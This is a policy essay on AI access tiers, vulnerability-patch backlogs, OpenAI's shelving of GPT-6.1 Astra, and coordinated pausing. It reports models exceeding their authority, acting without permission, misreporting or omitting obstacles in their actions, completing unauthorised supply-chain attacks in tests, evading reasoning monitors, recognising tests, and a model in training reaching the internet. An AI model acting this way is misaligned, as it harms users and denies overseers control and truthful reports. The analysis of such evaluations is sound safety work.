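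If applied to the June models, this rule could have been stricter than the government's final decision. If the assessor rates the model that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share without safeguards, both belong in Tier 3 and the public gets neither. If the assessor rates Fable 5 with its safeguards on, it might qualify for Tier 2, but a serious jailbreak could then move it to Tier 3 and suddenly cut off hundreds of millions of people. Regulators would have to decide beforehand how much safeguards should count in a model's rating and how serious a jailbreak must be to change its tier. Tier 3 would also exclude volunteer maintainers who belong to no organisation.

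The strongest reason to prefer an independent assessor is impartiality. Before the June directive, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a national security risk after the company raised ethical and safety concerns about the use of AI in war, and Anthropic had sued. There is no evidence that this dispute caused the directive, and the government also restricted OpenAI's model. But a decision by an assessor with no stake in the dispute would not have raised the suspicion of a link. Under Toh and Jain's scheme, the assessor would also have published its criteria in advance.

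Such a body could not have stopped the Commerce Department from using its export powers. To prevent that, Congress would have to limit the government's ability to suspend a certified model, perhaps by allowing it only in emergencies.

Toh and Jain also want an international organisation to publish the criteria, as the Internet Engineering Task Force does for the internet's technical standards. But companies follow internet standards because equipment that doesn't meet them can't communicate with other companies' equipment. A company that ignores an access tier faces no such penalty and may win customers by doing so. National laws would have to enforce the tiers, and a country trying to catch up in AI has little reason to pass such laws.

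## Widening, holding or withdrawing access

Whoever controls a restricted model has to keep deciding whether to admit more users, keep the current ones or withdraw access. The right choice can change even if the model stays the same, because attackers discover jailbreaks, defenders repair software and rivals release their own models.

### Conditions for changing access

A developer has good reason to widen access if outsiders have tried and failed to get past the safeguards, if defenders have repaired the worst flaws the model can find, or if attackers can already use something equally capable. It has good reason to withdraw access if somebody defeats the safeguards, if unapproved people gain access, or if the model goes beyond what its users have authorised.

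| Condition | Favours | What the developer can measure | What the measurement misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards hold | Widening | Share of outside testers' attacks that succeed on the most dangerous requests | Attackers with more time or better ideas |
| Defenders are prepared | Widening | Share of serious reported flaws that maintainers have repaired | Whether customers have installed the repairs |
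| Comparable models are public | Widening | Scores of public models on the same tasks with the same budget | Abilities that better elicitation would bring out |
| A jailbreak works | Withdrawal | Whether it can be repeated, and what it adds to existing tools | Jailbreaks that nobody has reported |
| Unapproved people have access | Withdrawal | Number of accounts and how long they were open | Intruders who behave like ordinary users |
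| The model exceeds its authority | Withdrawal | Share of test runs in which it does so | Behaviour that changes when the model recognises a test |

A comparable public model justifies release only if attackers can use that model for attacks. If a rival's model is equally capable but has strong safeguards, releasing one without safeguards would still add a lot of risk. Defenders fixing existing flaws can't justify removing the safeguards either, because programmers keep writing new code and the model will find flaws in that too. The state of the safeguards therefore matters most when deciding on access to a model that runs on the developer's own servers.

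Withdrawing access should require less evidence than widening it, because users may lose a few days' work if a withdrawal is mistaken, but a mistaken release can give an attacker an exploit that nobody can take back. Even a short withdrawal can be harmful if it cuts off a hospital's security team during an attack, so the developer should start with the smallest step that stops the danger, such as closing one account or switching off one function. The developer needs to prepare for these smaller steps in advance. Anthropic had to switch off two models for everyone during the government suspension in June because it could not check users' nationality.

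### Are defenders using their head start?

When OpenAI warned about Astra's cyber abilities in August, it said such models should help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers do. Anthropic publishes figures that show how far fixes lag behind discoveries, covering flaws that Claude models found in open-source software between 1 November 2025 and 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
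| Candidate flaws | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

Only about 12 per cent of the reported flaws had a known fix. The published findings include two critical flaws. One, in the encryption library wolfSSL, allowed anyone to forge a security certificate for any host. The other, in the messaging program Rocket.Chat, let an intruder bypass the login and gain an administrator's powers.

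#### What the 94.2 per cent means

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced, before anyone has checked whether it is real. Outside firms confirmed 94.2 per cent of the candidates they reviewed. At the same rate, the other 31,590 candidates would include nearly 30,000 further flaws, but the rate may be quite different for these because the firms did not review a random sample.

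The number of separate flaws that need repair is lower than the 6,009 confirmed findings. Anthropic counts a finding as confirmed even if it duplicates a known flaw, or if the flaw is real but the maintainers are unlikely to fix it, for example because attackers can't normally reach the affected code.

If the firms reviewed 400 of the unreviewed candidates, chosen at random, Anthropic could estimate the share that is genuine to within about five percentage points. That would take about a sixteenth as much reviewing as the firms have already done.

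#### Why patches lag

A model can search many programs at once, but people do most of the work that follows. A security firm has to reproduce each flaw, judge its severity and write a report. Anthropic calls this human review the "rate limiting step" in reporting, and says that it and its partners have confirmed many flaws they lack the capacity to report. It has sent 3,225 reports without outside review, sometimes because maintainers asked for them. This reduces the backlog but moves some of the checking to the maintainers.

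The maintainers then have to understand the report, write a fix, check that it breaks nothing else and release a new version. Many maintainers are volunteers, and the 680 projects in Anthropic's count had received an average of seven or eight reports each. Maintainers had not yet responded to 1,452 of the reports. A patch gives no protection until people install it, and Anthropic's figures do not cover installation.

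The 12 per cent figure is a little unfair to maintainers, because it includes reports that Anthropic had sent only days earlier. Some of the unreviewed reports may also be false alarms that need no patch. But even if half of them were, only about 18 per cent of the genuine flaws would have a known fix.

Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 projects by 22 May, according to Signal and Syntax's *Anthropic posts a disclosure dashboard for Claude Mythos security findings* (2026). Over the next 164 days the total rose by 3,491, or about 149 a week. Even if maintainers made all 629 patches in that period, they fixed only about 27 flaws a week. At that rate, they would need more than three years to fix the 4,458 reported flaws without a known fix, even if Anthropic reported nothing new.

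If all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, maintainers would have fixed 39 per cent of those flaws in more than five months. The real share is probably lower, because some of the patches must have been for later reports. It could be higher if many of the early reports were duplicates, which Anthropic has since removed from its totals. Epoch AI estimates that open-weights models trail the best closed ones by about four months, so attackers may get a similar tool before maintainers have dealt with most of the flaws Anthropic reported in the spring.

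Defenders are using their head start to find flaws much faster than they can repair them. Letting more people search the same open-source programs would mostly add to the backlog of unrepaired flaws. Admitting a bank or a software company that will search its own code makes more sense, because its staff can repair what they find. For open-source software, paying maintainers or sending them a tested repair with each report would probably help more than giving more people access.

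The figures are also a reason not to wait until defenders are ready. A developer that promised to hold a model back until maintainers had patched every reported flaw might still be waiting when open-weights models caught up. A more useful condition for release would cover only critical flaws in the most widely used programs and expire on a fixed date.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic widened access quickly. On 7 April it released Claude Mythos Preview only to a closed group of partners. Nine weeks later, on 9 June, it began selling Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public.

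Few defenders were prepared by then. Anthropic's partners had found thousands of flaws in their own systems, but most of the flaws Anthropic had reported in open-source software by May were probably still unfixed. Comparable models were becoming available. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview's original result on AISI's simulated company network, but it was also a hosted model with safeguards, so it did not give attackers unrestricted use of the same abilities.

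The decision therefore depended mainly on Fable 5's safeguards, which blocked cyber work that could serve both attack and defence. AISI had helped test them before the launch, but Anthropic does not appear to have announced in April what score they would need. Without an announced score, outsiders could not tell whether the safeguards had met a fixed standard or Anthropic had judged them good enough once the product was ready.

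Later events have given the decision some support. The jailbreak that led to the June suspension produced nothing that older public models could not also produce, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a stricter filter. Anthropic still reserves the version with looser safeguards for vetted users, which keeps the most dangerous uses restricted. The suspension also showed that Anthropic could reverse the release, so the nine-week wait is easier to defend than it would have been if Anthropic had released the weights.

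### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October, but cancelled the release in late September after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users what it had done. The decision had little to do with the risk of criminals misusing the model.

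Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in some tests the model carried on without asking for permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe or gave a false account of its actions. It had also improved by becoming less likely to give up on difficult tasks. The two changes may be connected, because a model that keeps trying after an obstacle is more useful, but the obstacle is sometimes a restriction it should obey.

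Restricting GPT-6.1 to vetted users would not have solved this problem, because vetting keeps out people with bad intentions, while a model that exceeds its instructions can harm an honest user or someone else whose systems it reaches. Shelving the model was a better response, though it protected customers but not OpenAI's own staff and systems.

#### A bar without a number

According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Jain told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-6.1 did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the Wall Street Journal's report did not name. OpenAI does not appear to have published the results, so outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short or what score a later version would need.

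OpenAI could have stated a measurable condition, since it already had a suitable test, which gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its production safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did.

But a different test of the same two models suggested the opposite. In a simulation with OpenAI's standard safeguards off, AISI checked whether models would carry out an unauthorised supply-chain attack, planting harmful code in software that other people rely on. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent, while GPT-5.5 never did in a smaller set of tests. Astra sometimes took an action after concluding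 that it was outside its permitted scope.

GPT-6 Astra looked much safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in its developer's test but much more dangerous in AISI's. AISI noted that the models may have behaved differently because they suspected they were in a simulation, but the models still broke their instructions. A developer that promises to release a model only if the model stays within its authority needs to name the tests in advance, and should include at least one that someone else designed.

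#### What replaced it

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 partly for a similar fault. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests and, in some tests, was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning.

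These results do not prove that OpenAI lowered its bar. GPT-6.2 may have done much better than GPT-6.1 while still doing slightly worse than GPT-6. OpenAI also strengthened its monitoring, and it tightened the model's refusals after finding that jailbreaks worked more often. It warned that the stricter cyber safeguards may hinder some legitimate security research (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates*, 2026). But outsiders can't check whether GPT-6.2 reached the score that GPT-6.1 missed, because they don't know what that score was.

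OpenAI set a clearer condition for resuming training. After a model in training got onto the internet on 20 September, the company stopped training its most capable models until it had added further precautions. It resumed in October with internet access blocked, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Its testing agents had found weaknesses in almost every service that still gave the models limited access. "No internet access" is a better condition than "adequate safeguards" because an inspector can check whether a connection exists.

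### Promises made in advance

A promise to stop is easier to make before a developer has a valuable model waiting for release. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed that leading developers make this promise together.

1. Each developer, or an outside auditor, tests its most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models, restricts access to similar models already in use, and publishes no related research.
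3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The first developer secures the model, investigates the capability and adds safeguards, with outside help if necessary.
5. The developers resume only when they have met a safety threshold.

Alaga and Schuett suggest making the threshold for resuming stricter than the one for pausing. For example, developers might pause if a model exceeds its authority in 5 per cent of tests, and resume only when the rate falls below 1 per cent. Otherwise a lucky result on a repeated test could end the pause even though the model had not improved.

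They describe four versions of the scheme.

| Version | Who decides when to resume | What discourages cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each developer | Public pressure and whistleblowers |
| Agreement between developers | The developers together | Contractual penalties |
| One auditor for all of them | The auditor | The auditor's access to the models |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | Investigations and fines |

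They particularly favour a shared auditor as a compromise between what would work well and what companies might accept. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes it the nearest existing equivalent. But its announced role is to assess and report, and neither company has said that METR can order a pause or warn competitors.

A shared pause needs very reliable tests, because one mistake would stop several companies. If five developers each tested four models a year, and each model had a 2 per cent chance of failing wrongly, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be

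1 − 0.98<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.33

Alaga and Schuett therefore want a high threshold, but one that is too high would miss dangerous models. They also warn that if developers used different auditors, a company that had fallen behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up.

Competition law is another obstacle, because an agreement between rivals to withhold products can look like a cartel even if its purpose is safety. Alaga and Schuett, who are not competition lawyers, think separate contracts with a third party might avoid this problem. They also suggest that governments could consider a limited exemption.

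The events of 2026 came closest to the voluntary version, which Alaga and Schuett consider the weakest. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, its competitors kept developing similar models. Anthropic had already weakened its promise to pause, and OpenAI paused alone in September.

OpenAI had strong incentives to resume. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, though this timing does not show that OpenAI released the model too early. Incentives like these might cause a private contract to fail. A company that expected a new model to earn $1 billion a month would lose less by paying a $100 million penalty than by waiting even two weeks. A legal requirement could carry larger penalties and let a regulator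 decide when the pause ends, but it would bind only companies within that regulator's jurisdiction.
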